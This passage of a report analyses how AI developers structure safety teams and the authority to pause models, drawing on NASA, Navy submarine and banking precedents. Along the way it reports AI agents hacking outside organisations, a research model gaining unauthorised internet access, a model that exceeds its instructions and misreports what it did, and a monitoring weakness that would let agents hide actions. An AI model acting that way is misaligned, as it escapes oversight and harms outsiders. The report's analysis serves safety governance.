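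The choice depends on how the company tends to miss dangers. If evaluators keep hearing about new features only just before launch, the company should move them closer to the teams building those features. If they know about flaws but leave them out of their reports, someone other than the product manager should decide their pay and promotion.

### Specialists with a separate employer inside the company

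A company can combine the two by placing safety specialists in product groups while a central safety office hires them, sets their pay and decides on promotions. The specialists attend their group's design meetings and read its code. The product manager can comment on their work but has no say in their pay. Banks use a form of this when risk managers work beside traders but answer to a chief risk officer. NASA gave some engineers separate funding and authority after it lost the shuttle Columbia.

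The mixed form can need a lot of people. For example, a company with 12 product groups and four kinds of danger would need 48 people to put one expert on each danger in every group. A smaller version has one generalist in each group and three experts on each danger in the central office, or 12 + 4 × 3 = 24 people. It works only if the generalists can recognise a problem that needs an expert and the experts have time to help.

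Being paid by a central office doesn't make a specialist fully independent. After two years of eating lunch and working to deadlines with a product group, most people will want its launch to succeed, and some will hope for a job there. The central office can rotate its specialists, though with each move they lose some knowledge of the product and some of the trust that gets them invited to meetings. It should also record when each specialist first heard of each project, because a product group can leave specialists out even if it can't sack them.

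At some companies, people in many groups do this work without independence from product managers. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), an interview study at eight technology companies, notes that AI ethics teams are so new and small that contractors and volunteers do much to shape ethics practices. A volunteer who checks a product while also working on it still depends on the product manager for promotion.

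### OpenAI's reorganisations

OpenAI has repeatedly created a team for one part of its safety work and then moved the team's members to other teams. It formed the Superalignment team in July 2023 to study how to control superhuman AI, and dissolved it in May 2024 after both of its leaders left. John Schulman, the co-founder who led the company's alignment work, moved to Anthropic that August, according to Obsolete, a freelance journalist's newsletter.

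Miles Brundage led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team and advised the company's executives and board on how well OpenAI and the world were preparing for AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage writes that the teams he led also started the company's programme of outside red teaming and drove its first several system cards.

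When Brundage left in October 2024, the team's economists moved under OpenAI's new chief economist and the remaining staff joined various other teams. He helped transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, a team Joshua Achiam was building. The handover was fairly orderly, but Brundage says where the people and projects went without naming anyone who would take over his job of telling the board where the company fell short.

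Sam Altman had announced Achiam's appointment on 25 September 2024. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the team was meant to promote the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In early 2026 OpenAI moved the team's seven employees to other teams and gave Achiam the title of chief futurist. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* reports that he resigned in July, four days before news broke that the head of safety systems was also leaving.

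Mission Alignment, a team of seven people promoting the company's mission, could hardly replace Superalignment, a research team on the control of superhuman AI, although The Next Web calls it the successor. Lists of dissolved safety teams therefore include quite different kinds of loss. For each team, who took over the work matters more than whether the name survived.

The July 2026 change affected far more of the safety staff. OpenAI had separate Alignment and Safety Systems teams, both named in *Hello World*, the first post on its alignment blog. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems for two years, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Chen wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role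 in shaping key model, product and launch decisions", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

Critics cited by The Next Web replied that a safety team inside research has less independence, and less leverage to delay a product, than one with a separate reporting line. A manager in charge of both research and safety can order a change to a training run without negotiating with another department, but can also settle a conflict between a research deadline and a safety concern alone, without anyone higher up hearing about it.

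News of the merger broke a day before OpenAI's agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for the most powerful models were in a messy reorganisation around then. Staff misjudged the warnings in May and June, before the merger, so the merger is unlikely to explain those misjudgments. It may have made the response harder, but no public evidence shows that it did.

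OpenAI has also broken up teams that don't work on safety. In November 2026 it split up its robotics team, moving the researchers under Chen and the applied and hardware staff into the organisation led by Greg Brockman, the company's president. Ryan, in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*, reports that the company expected faster progress from the change. Breaking up a safety team therefore doesn't prove that managers wanted less safety work. But neglect is easier to miss in safety work, where it may go unnoticed until an accident, than in robotics, where it leaves the company with a robot that doesn't work.

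### What happened to the Preparedness team

The Preparedness team assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to prevent one. It had three heads in under three years. OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry to research on AI reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the role in about March 2025 to work on healthcare applications. Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic to lead the team in February 2026.

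In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for biological risks and cybersecurity. Scandinaro stayed at the company to study AI that improves itself. According to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, Brockman said the restructuring would bring research, safety, security and model development closer together.

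On 18 August OpenAI denied part of this. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web for *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the same statement to another outlet. The Next Web added that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

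In both accounts, different senior people lead the work on different dangers, and neither suggests that the work has stopped. The accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. Only OpenAI says that all of them report to Jain.

The disagreement may be about what counts as a team. In April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that preparedness work was spread across several teams working on capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. Governance had moved to the Safety Advisory Group, the panel that advises on releases. If that description was accurate, much of the dispersal happened more than a year before the report. Three specialists with the same manager could be a team on the organisation chart but rarely work together. To settle the question, we would need to know whether the specialists share a budget and who compares their findings.

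The Next Web argues that a named team used to decide whether a model had reached a critical threshold. Under the 2025 framework, though, the panel made recommendations and company leadership decided. Preparedness staff produced evidence, so the loss may be that no one person is now responsible for the evidence on every danger. Jain might now have that responsibility, but she also runs the rest of safety systems.

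OpenAI's pause of some Astra work in August counts against the most pessimistic reading of the team's reported break-up. The pause came within about two weeks of the break-up, so someone was still running the tests and getting the results to people who acted on them. However, the old team may have begun those tests, and hacking was the danger getting the most attention at OpenAI that month. A slower problem in biology would be a harder test of the new arrangement.

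### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind divide the work

Anthropic also divides the work. In a 2024 account of how it was applying its safety framework, the company said the Frontier Red Team, which tests for dangerous abilities, and Alignment Science were mainly responsible for working out how models could cause severe harm. A third team, Alignment Stress-Testing, looks for faults in the company's alignment methods and evaluations.

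The October 2024 framework placed a Responsible Scaling Officer above them, making one person responsible for the whole policy. The officer approved training and release decisions with the chief executive and had to make sure the work received enough resources. But Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, so this role too combined research and safety.

A 2024 post by Shah, Farquhar and Dragan describes Google DeepMind's structure. The AGI safety team contained both alignment researchers and a Frontier Safety group that tested models for dangerous abilities. The team was part of a larger organisation, led by Dragan, that also did safety training on the then-current Gemini models. The staff who tested models therefore shared a senior manager with some of the staff who made them safer. Under Google DeepMind's safety framework, councils of senior staff also review the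 company's response when a model approaches a threshold.

According to the documents, all three developers have specialists in several groups, with an officer or a committee above them. The descriptions of Anthropic and Google DeepMind are one or two years old, and Anthropic has since moved dozens of people into safety work. Outsiders can't tell from the documents who sets an evaluator's pay, so they can't tell whether any of the three protects its specialists as the mixed form requires.

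### What reorganisations do to relationships and memory

Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Most had neither the authority to require a change nor a budget to pay for one, so they relied on personal influence. One found out who had the most sway in a product team before presenting results to it. Another had to judge how often she could message engineers without annoying them. Many disguised the subject, and one said she very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help make a better product.

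A reorganisation can remove much of this influence in a day. The ethics worker then has to find the persuasive person in a new team and convince a new manager that the work matters. If each reorganisation moves 30 per cent of the people an evaluator relies on, about a third of the original contacts will still be in place after three reorganisations (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34).

Companies also lose track of what they have already tried. An intern in the study had three bosses in three months and couldn't access knowledge that might have kept him from repeating earlier projects. He thought managers treated the organisation chart like a website, constantly testing small changes to see which improved the metrics.

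The evidence is thin. Several participants mentioned frequent reorganisations, but the only detailed example comes from that intern, and the researchers partly inferred the damage to relationships. They contacted more than 150 people, but many refused to take part because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so the sample may not be typical. Most participants also worked on fairness and similar problems rather than catastrophic risks. Reorganisations can also help, for instance by separating an evaluator from a product group that has become too friendly.

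Even so, the study explains why a reorganisation may hurt a safety unit more than a product team. A product team that changes managers still has customers, revenue and a launch date. Safety staff who work by persuasion lose more because they rely mostly on their contacts. A formal right to see designs early would survive a change of manager, and so would a written list of open findings with a named person responsible for each. A former OpenAI employee who worked without such records told Obsolete, "I could never really tell what we had promised". The employee also couldn't tell whether the company had kept its promises or who was working on them.

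### An experiment with teams of AI agents

Researchers can compare organizational structures more easily in software than in a real company. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to either one AI agent or a team of nine running on the same model. In the team, a project-manager agent split the job into eight parts and handed each to a coding agent. The agents shared a goal, and none was instructed to misbehave.

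In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the safety goal meant treating at least 27. Even with perfect diagnosis, that costs (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient, so the agents could not meet both goals and had to choose between them.

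Teams usually made worse choices than single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, the team's detection rate for sepsis was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, which means it missed about 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less with two weaker models.

The models ranked differently on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A good result from a single agent, or from a team on a different task, was therefore a poor guide to how a team would do.

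To try to close the gap, the researchers then made one coding agent the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. Separately, they had the project manager write a safety document for everyone before dividing up the work. The table shows the results for the sepsis task across all five models. The last column is the gain that remains after adjusting for whether any agent tested the whole system, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

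| Arrangement | Gain in cases caught over the ordinary team | Gain left after allowing for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points | 3 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 14 points |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 points | 12 points |

Most of the single agent's advantage disappears once these three behaviours are taken into account. Agents in ordinary teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, and some noticed that patients were going untreated but did nothing because the problem was outside their part of the work. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. The safety lead helped mainly because one agent now had the job of checking the whole system. The document hardly changed how often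 agents tested the system, and seems to have made each agent more cautious instead.

Combining the lead and the document worked most reliably, though on the news task it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system didn't reliably help either. In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command raised the ethics score of a team running on Opus 4.1 above the single agent's.

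The explanation for the gap is less certain than the gap itself. An AI model labelled the agents' behaviour with access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels even though it had to support them with quotations. Trying to fix a fault is also very close to catching more patients, so a strong link between them isn't surprising. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained the gap for only one model. All five models came from Anthropic, where two of the researchers work.

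The subjects were AI agents, so the experiment illustrates diffusion of responsibility but doesn't measure it in human organisations. Agents have no careers to protect or friends on other teams. They may also keep to their assigned part more strictly than an employee would, because their training rewards following instructions.

People show a similar effect. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students listen over an intercom to what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85 per cent went for help before the fit ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others were listening. If five people in the second group decided independently, the chance that at least one would go is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84 per cent, about the same as for one person who thought they were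 alone.

The same could happen with OpenAI's emergency alerts. According to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the most severe alerts page the safety, security and research teams together, and all three share the job of pausing the activity. The teams can cover for one another at night, but each can also wait for another to act, so the company should decide in advance which of them has to act if the others don't.

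### Questions for a dispersed structure

A company can spread its specialists widely and still have one person responsible for each danger. Someone judging such a structure can put these questions to several employees separately, since conflicting answers usually mean that nobody has the job:

- Who is responsible for each capability threshold in the safety framework, and who takes over when that person is away?
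- Who looks for dangers that fall between two specialities, and when did that person last test the whole system instead of its parts?
- Can the person responsible for a danger get tests, computing power and repairs from a team that reports to someone else?
- Who decides that person's pay and promotion, and does the decision-maker also have a launch date to meet?
- Who received the open findings and unfinished promises of the last team the company dissolved, and what has happened to each of them since?
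- When an alert reaches several teams, which one must act if the others are silent?

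## Authority to delay or stop a model

Naming one person who must act on an alert is of little use if that person can only ask someone else to stop the model. Developers use words like "approval" and "sign-off" for several quite different powers, and a bad test result may halt a launch under only some of them.

### Advice, signatures, vetoes and automatic stops

An adviser, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, gives an opinion and someone else decides. A required signature is stronger, because a release has to wait until a named person signs. With a veto, one person can block a release unless a higher body reverses the decision. An automatic stop is a rule, written in advance, that work halts under a certain condition until someone decides to restart it.

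| Kind of authority | If the safety unit objects | Who can usually overrule it | What goes on record | Who has to prove their case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Work continues unless a manager steps in | The manager who asked for the advice | Often nothing | Those who want to wait |
| Required signature | Work waits | Someone more senior, who signs instead | The substitute signature | Those who want to proceed |
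| Veto | Work ends | A named higher body, such as the board | The appeal and its result | Those who want to proceed, on appeal |
| Automatic stop | Work has already halted | Whoever can restart the work or rewrite the rule | The restart, or the new rule | Those who want to restart |

A company can weaken any of these typical arrangements. A required signature gives a safety unit little power to stop a model if the chief executive can quickly choose another signer. The outcome of the unit's most recent refusal is therefore useful evidence of how much authority it has.

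The burden of proof matters most when tests are inconclusive. Suppose a developer tests 100 models, of which 10 are unsafe. The tests clear 60 of the safe models and expose 4 of the unsafe ones, but are inconclusive for the other 36, of which 30 are safe and 6 are unsafe. If evaluators have to prove danger, the company releases all 36. If the product team has to prove safety, the company holds back all 36, delaying five safe models for every unsafe one. That delay is worthwhile if an unsafe model could help someone build a biological weapon, but not if the worst it could do is minor, such as recommending a bad restaurant.

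Requiring more signatures also causes more delay. If five people must approve a release, and each independently refuses 5 per cent of safe models by mistake, the company holds up about 23 per cent of its safe models (1 − 0.95⁵). Each signer may also leave the checking to the others.

### NASA before Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. A rubber seal in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch with the seals colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers objected strongly. Thiokol's managers then talked in private, overruled their engineers and recommended the launch.

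One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, told the presidential commission on the accident that engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but at that evening's meeting they had to show that it wasn't. They didn't have enough data on cold seals to do so. According to the commission's *Report to the President* (1986), the senior officials who made the final decision never heard about the engineers' original advice, which Thiokol had overruled.

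Nobody had invited NASA's safety staff to the discussion. In a chapter called "The Silent Safety Program", the commission found that NASA had cut safety and quality staff at headquarters and at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, and that Marshall kept cutting staff as flights increased. According to figures Senator Al Gore released in May 1986, the number of safety and quality staff across NASA had fallen by about 70 per cent since 1970. At two centres, the safety offices also reported to the managers whose work they were supposed to check.

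NASA created a headquarters safety office after the accident. The office set policy but didn't control the safety staff working on the shuttle. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers tried three times to get photographs of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers didn't obtain them. Columbia broke up on its return, killing its crew of seven.

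The *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003) describes the same reversal of the burden of proof as in 1986, with engineers "having to prove that the situation was unsafe". Their task was even harder than Boisjoly's, because they needed the photographs to make their case but had to make a case before they could get them. Safety representatives attended the meetings but were largely passive. Their organisations depended on the shuttle programme for most of their money, so the managers responsible for cost and schedule also decided how much safety checking to fund.

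NASA had strict technical rules, but the programme could waive them. The board counted 4,222 parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle and its crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set standards, decide every request to waive them, determine which events counted as abnormal and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. The shuttle programme would still choose launch dates but could no longer waive safety rules itself. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also recommended giving the headquarters safety office its own funding and direct control of the shuttle's safety staff.

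In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety went on record against the next shuttle launch because they worried about foam on the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew safely in July. One safe flight doesn't prove him right, but this time everyone knew who had objected, why, and who had accepted the risk.

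### How the US Navy certifies submarines

The submarine USS Thresher sank in April 1963 with 129 people on board, probably after a pipe joint failed and let in seawater. Two months later the US Navy set up SUBSAFE, a programme that covers only the parts that keep the sea out and those that bring a flooding submarine back to the surface. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, explains how it works in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011).

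The Navy divides authority among three groups. A programme manager is responsible for building the submarine on time and within budget. A separate technical authority sets the standards and decides which designs are acceptable, and the manager can choose only from those. A third group checks that the shipyard has followed the rules. If a manager wants to use a cheaper valve, the technical authority must accept it first, even if the submarine is behind schedule.

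Certification requires what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, meaning measurements, test results and other records that someone else can verify. If the record for a critical weld is missing, the weld fails certification, even if it is probably sound and an experienced welder vouches for it. Auditors examine each submarine before its sea trials and also audit the shipyards and offices that produce the records.

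Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. Since 1963, it has lost one at sea, USS Scorpion in 1968, which didn't have SUBSAFE certification.

This comparison slightly overstates the programme's effect, because the earliest submarines were far more dangerous than those of the 1960s. A fairer comparison starts in 1945. The Navy lost three submarines in the next 18 years, and at that rate it would have lost about ten since 1963. But one of the three sank after a battery explosion and another after a collision, and SUBSAFE might not have prevented those losses. The Navy also has fewer submarines today. SUBSAFE doesn't explain the whole improvement, but luck is unlikely to explain more than 60 years without losing a certified submarine.

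AI evaluators can't copy all of SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program. The Navy knows which joints keep water out of a submarine, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a model could cause harm. A developer can still adopt the rule that missing required evidence delays approval. Apollo Research ran out of time to assess Claude Opus 4.6 and gave no assessment. Under a SUBSAFE-style rule, this would have delayed the release if Anthropic had listed the assessment as required.

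### Does this apply to companies with rivals?

One objection is that the Navy, unlike an AI developer, could not lose customers to a competitor while it checked its welds. The objection applies less clearly to NASA, because before 1986 the shuttle competed with Europe's Ariane rocket to launch commercial satellites. Commercial pressure also played a part in the Challenger decision, since the commission concluded that managers at Thiokol, a private company, had changed their recommendation "to accommodate a major customer".

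Even so, neither organisation risked going out of business by waiting. Their records show how authority works under schedule and budget pressure, but not whether a company would keep funding a strong safety function while a rival did without one. Banks provide better evidence, since their risk managers can cost them profitable business that a competitor will take.

### Chief risk officers in the financial crisis

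In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at more than 70 of the largest listed American bank holding companies. Part of the index measured whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was a senior executive and one of the five best paid, and the ratio of the officer's pay to the chief executive's. The rest covered the board's risk committee, including how often it met and how much banking experience its members had.

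The measure of tail risk, the danger of very large losses, was based on the average return on a bank's shares over the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year, about 12 days. Banks with a higher index before the crisis had lower tail risk during it. They also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns. From 1995 to 2010, a higher index in one year went with lower tail risk the next.

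The officer's reporting line also seems to matter. In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012), Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid studied 372 American banks in 2007 and 2008. Banks where the chief risk officer reported to the board rather than the chief executive had smaller declines in share price, and their return on equity held up better. More familiar signs of good governance, such as the independence of the directors, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse results.

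These results would look much the same if risk officers had no influence. A cautious bank may appoint a powerful risk officer and also make fewer risky loans, so it would survive a crisis better with or without the officer. *This Time Is the Same* (2012), by Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Robert Prilmeier and René Stulz, gives some support to this explanation. Banks that did badly in the 1998 financial crisis tended to do badly again a decade later, which suggests that a bank's appetite for risk persists.

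Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this problem by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any trait that doesn't change. But a new chief executive who wants a safer bank might promote the risk officer and cut risky lending in the same year, and the cut would then look like a result of the promotion. An experiment that randomly assigned strong risk officers to some banks would settle the question, but nobody has run one.

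The failure of Lehman Brothers shows why an officer's title is not enough. Lehman had internal limits that were meant to stop it automatically from taking too much risk, but the executives they restrained could change them. Anton Valukas, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, reported in 2010 that executives had treated the limits as flexible and had raised them in 2007 when the bank exceeded them. They also replaced the chief risk officer that year.

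The studies also measure harm to the banks and their shareholders. An AI developer's owners may lose very little when its model helps someone attack a hospital, so they have less reason than a bank's owners to want a powerful risk officer. On balance, the bank evidence makes it likely that senior and independent risk staff reduce losses under competition. It supports having these staff report directly to the board more than it supports giving them any particular kind of veto.

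### Who decides at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

For most releases, OpenAI's 2025 framework relies on the Safety Advisory Group's advice to the chief executive. It comes closer to an automatic stop for models at the Critical level, where OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. But the company writes that standard itself and judges whether it has met it.

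OpenAI's 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts is stricter in one respect, because anyone who wants to continue a training run has to prove that the alert is false. An engineer may therefore have a clearer duty to stop a run than the Safety Advisory Group has to stop a launch.

Anthropic's first safety framework, in 2023, came close to an automatic stop, because the company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind their abilities. On 24 February 2026, it replaced the framework and dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

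A serious argument for the change is that if one careful developer stops while three careless ones continue, the most capable models will soon come from the careless ones, and the pause may have made the world less safe. But every developer can say the same about the others. The exception also applies whenever rivals are close behind, which is when a safety unit most needs a rule to cite. Anthropic can still choose to pause, and did so later in the year, but its evaluators can no longer cite a promise to pause and have to persuade its leaders instead.

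Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that reaches a critical capability level needs approval before general release. Staff prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a corporate governance body must find it adequate. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to release the model. But Google has several such bodies, and the framework doesn't specify which one decides in every case or who could reverse its decision.

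None of the three companies' public frameworks gives an evaluation unit its own veto. Evaluators supply evidence to executives or committees, who may hold back a model for good or bad reasons.

### What the companies held back in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed important work in the second half of 2026. The table sets out what led to each delay and who explained it publicly, which isn't necessarily who made the decision.

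| Work held back | When | What came first | Who explained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI models intended for release | Two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, with the largest run on hold until 28 August | The incident | Sam Altman and Mia Glaese |
| Work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | From 7 August | Test results | OpenAI, in an unsigned post |
| Higher-risk training environments at Anthropic | Several weeks in the summer | Claude models' break-ins at three organisations | Anthropic |
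| Astra's most advanced hacking abilities | At its release in September | Test results | OpenAI, in an unsigned post |
| Training of OpenAI's most capable models | Late September to 1 October | A research model's unauthorised internet access | OpenAI |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Announced 28 September | Researchers' concerns | Saachi Jain |
| First training stage of Anthropic's next model | November to January 2027 | No particular incident, according to Anthropic | Dario Amodei |

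Three of the seven cases followed an incident, and another three followed test results or researchers' concerns. But the latter three also fell within about ten weeks of the discovery of the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI's managers had unusually strong reasons to be careful. The same test results might have had less effect in a year without such an incident.

### OpenAI's August pause and the limits on Astra

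OpenAI first responded to the incident by stopping its leading models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume, as OpenAI explained on 18 August. A large part of the company's research therefore stayed paused until staff judged it safe to resume. OpenAI admitted that the new security rules had caused great cost and delay.

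This kind of stop also halts the safety unit's own experiments, which need the same models and tools. OpenAI dealt with this by moving safety and alignment work to the new secure environments first. Other developers should plan for this too, because evaluators most need to run tests during an emergency pause.

Altman said the company paused because it had committed to step in when models' abilities outpaced its ability to keep them safe, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. Glaese, who oversees safety research, told reporters that all the measures were meant to prevent another incident like the Hugging Face one, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*. Both explanations can be true, but only Altman's suggests that the company might have paused without an attack.

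The Astra decision came from the evaluators' work. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on the night of 6 August that Astra might have reached the Critical level, and it announced the new controls within a day. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as a requirement of OpenAI's framework.

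Here uncertainty about the Critical level was enough to trigger the controls, so the burden of proof was on those who wanted to continue. If OpenAI had waited until it was sure, it would have acted 25 days later, on 1 September. But it stopped only the work on Astra that fell short of the new rules and continued the rest. Whether that met the framework's requirement to halt development depends on whether the controls were good enough, which OpenAI judged for itself.

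OpenAI could restrict one of Astra's abilities rather than release the model in full or shelve it. The company planned to offer advanced hacking features first to a small group of testers, and later to more people who defend computer systems. It had also trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. When testers tried to trick the model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some attempts still succeeded, OpenAI added filters and monitored risky accounts more closely.

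OpenAI also checked for the behaviour that had caused the July incident by giving models the hardest tasks from the same hacking test and leaving tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, pursued those targets in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. This is good evidence of progress on a known problem, although a model trained after the incident should do well on a test based on it.

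Partial limits can help a safety unit, because executives will agree to restrict a feature more readily than to cancel a launch. But such limits can also give executives an easy compromise when they should delay the launch. An evaluation unit should say in its report whether the limits would solve the problem or only reduce it.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models and promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It resumed training on 1 October, after just over a week, and announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

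Restarts deserve as much scrutiny as pauses. In July, the people who approved a restart at OpenAI apparently did not know about an important warning. This time, the company cut off internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their closed environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws before training resumed.

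That is a much better test than a manager's assurance, but OpenAI alone still decided when it had done enough. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. SUBSAFE requires someone outside the programme to check repairs before a submarine returns to sea.

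GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest public case of a finding that stopped a release. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that researchers had raised concerns about the model. Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and for telling users accurately what it had done. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, she described a trade-off between a lazy model that gives up at the first obstacle and one that never gives up and may ignore a restriction. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models but too willing to exceed its instructions.

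It isn't publicly known whether Jain could have refused the release herself or had to convince Altman. Outsiders could have seen the difference only if Altman had wanted to launch despite her objection. He may have been easy to convince that week, because training was already paused and AI executives were due to meet at the White House the next day. OpenAI had also begun releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, so it had less to lose by holding back an upgrade than it would have had by holding back its only new model.

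### Anthropic's two delays

Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability, according to its August post on improving alignment and security. The pause followed the break-ins by Claude models. Like OpenAI's response to Hugging Face, it shows that the company could stop work quickly once it knew of harm to outsiders, but it is weaker evidence of what an evaluator could stop beforehand.

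The second delay is more unusual because Anthropic says no incident prompted it. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The company is using the time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) against theft and to improve the model's alignment. Smaller research projects continue. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that the company plans to wait longer if the improvements aren't good enough by January.

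*Same Song, New Ticker*, a software engineer's blog post on techtrenches.dev, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. Anthropic also decides when the improvements are good enough. The post notes that the company released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, so it released the products that already earn money and delayed a model customers hadn't seen.

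The same post contains the best evidence that the delay is real. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had recently put off training a new base model for more than a month, and a false statement there could bring legal penalties. The filing also shows that the company had made the decision at least five weeks before Amodei's essay presented it to the public. It doesn't show who proposed the delay or whether anyone in the company argued against it.

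Anthropic is also trying out a limited automatic stop. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, staff may not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, which gives evaluators time with it first. Staff may still use it for safety and security work once they have judged it safe for internal use. But Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, and a project to make a model follow instructions better could reasonably count as either safety or capabilities research.

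### Stops that would bind every developer

Amodei calls for laws that could make every leading developer wait, though he still thinks stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable. Under his proposals, authorities could use a clear procedure to block a release, an internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and a regulator could extend the wait. Executives could no longer overrule these blocks or delays by themselves.

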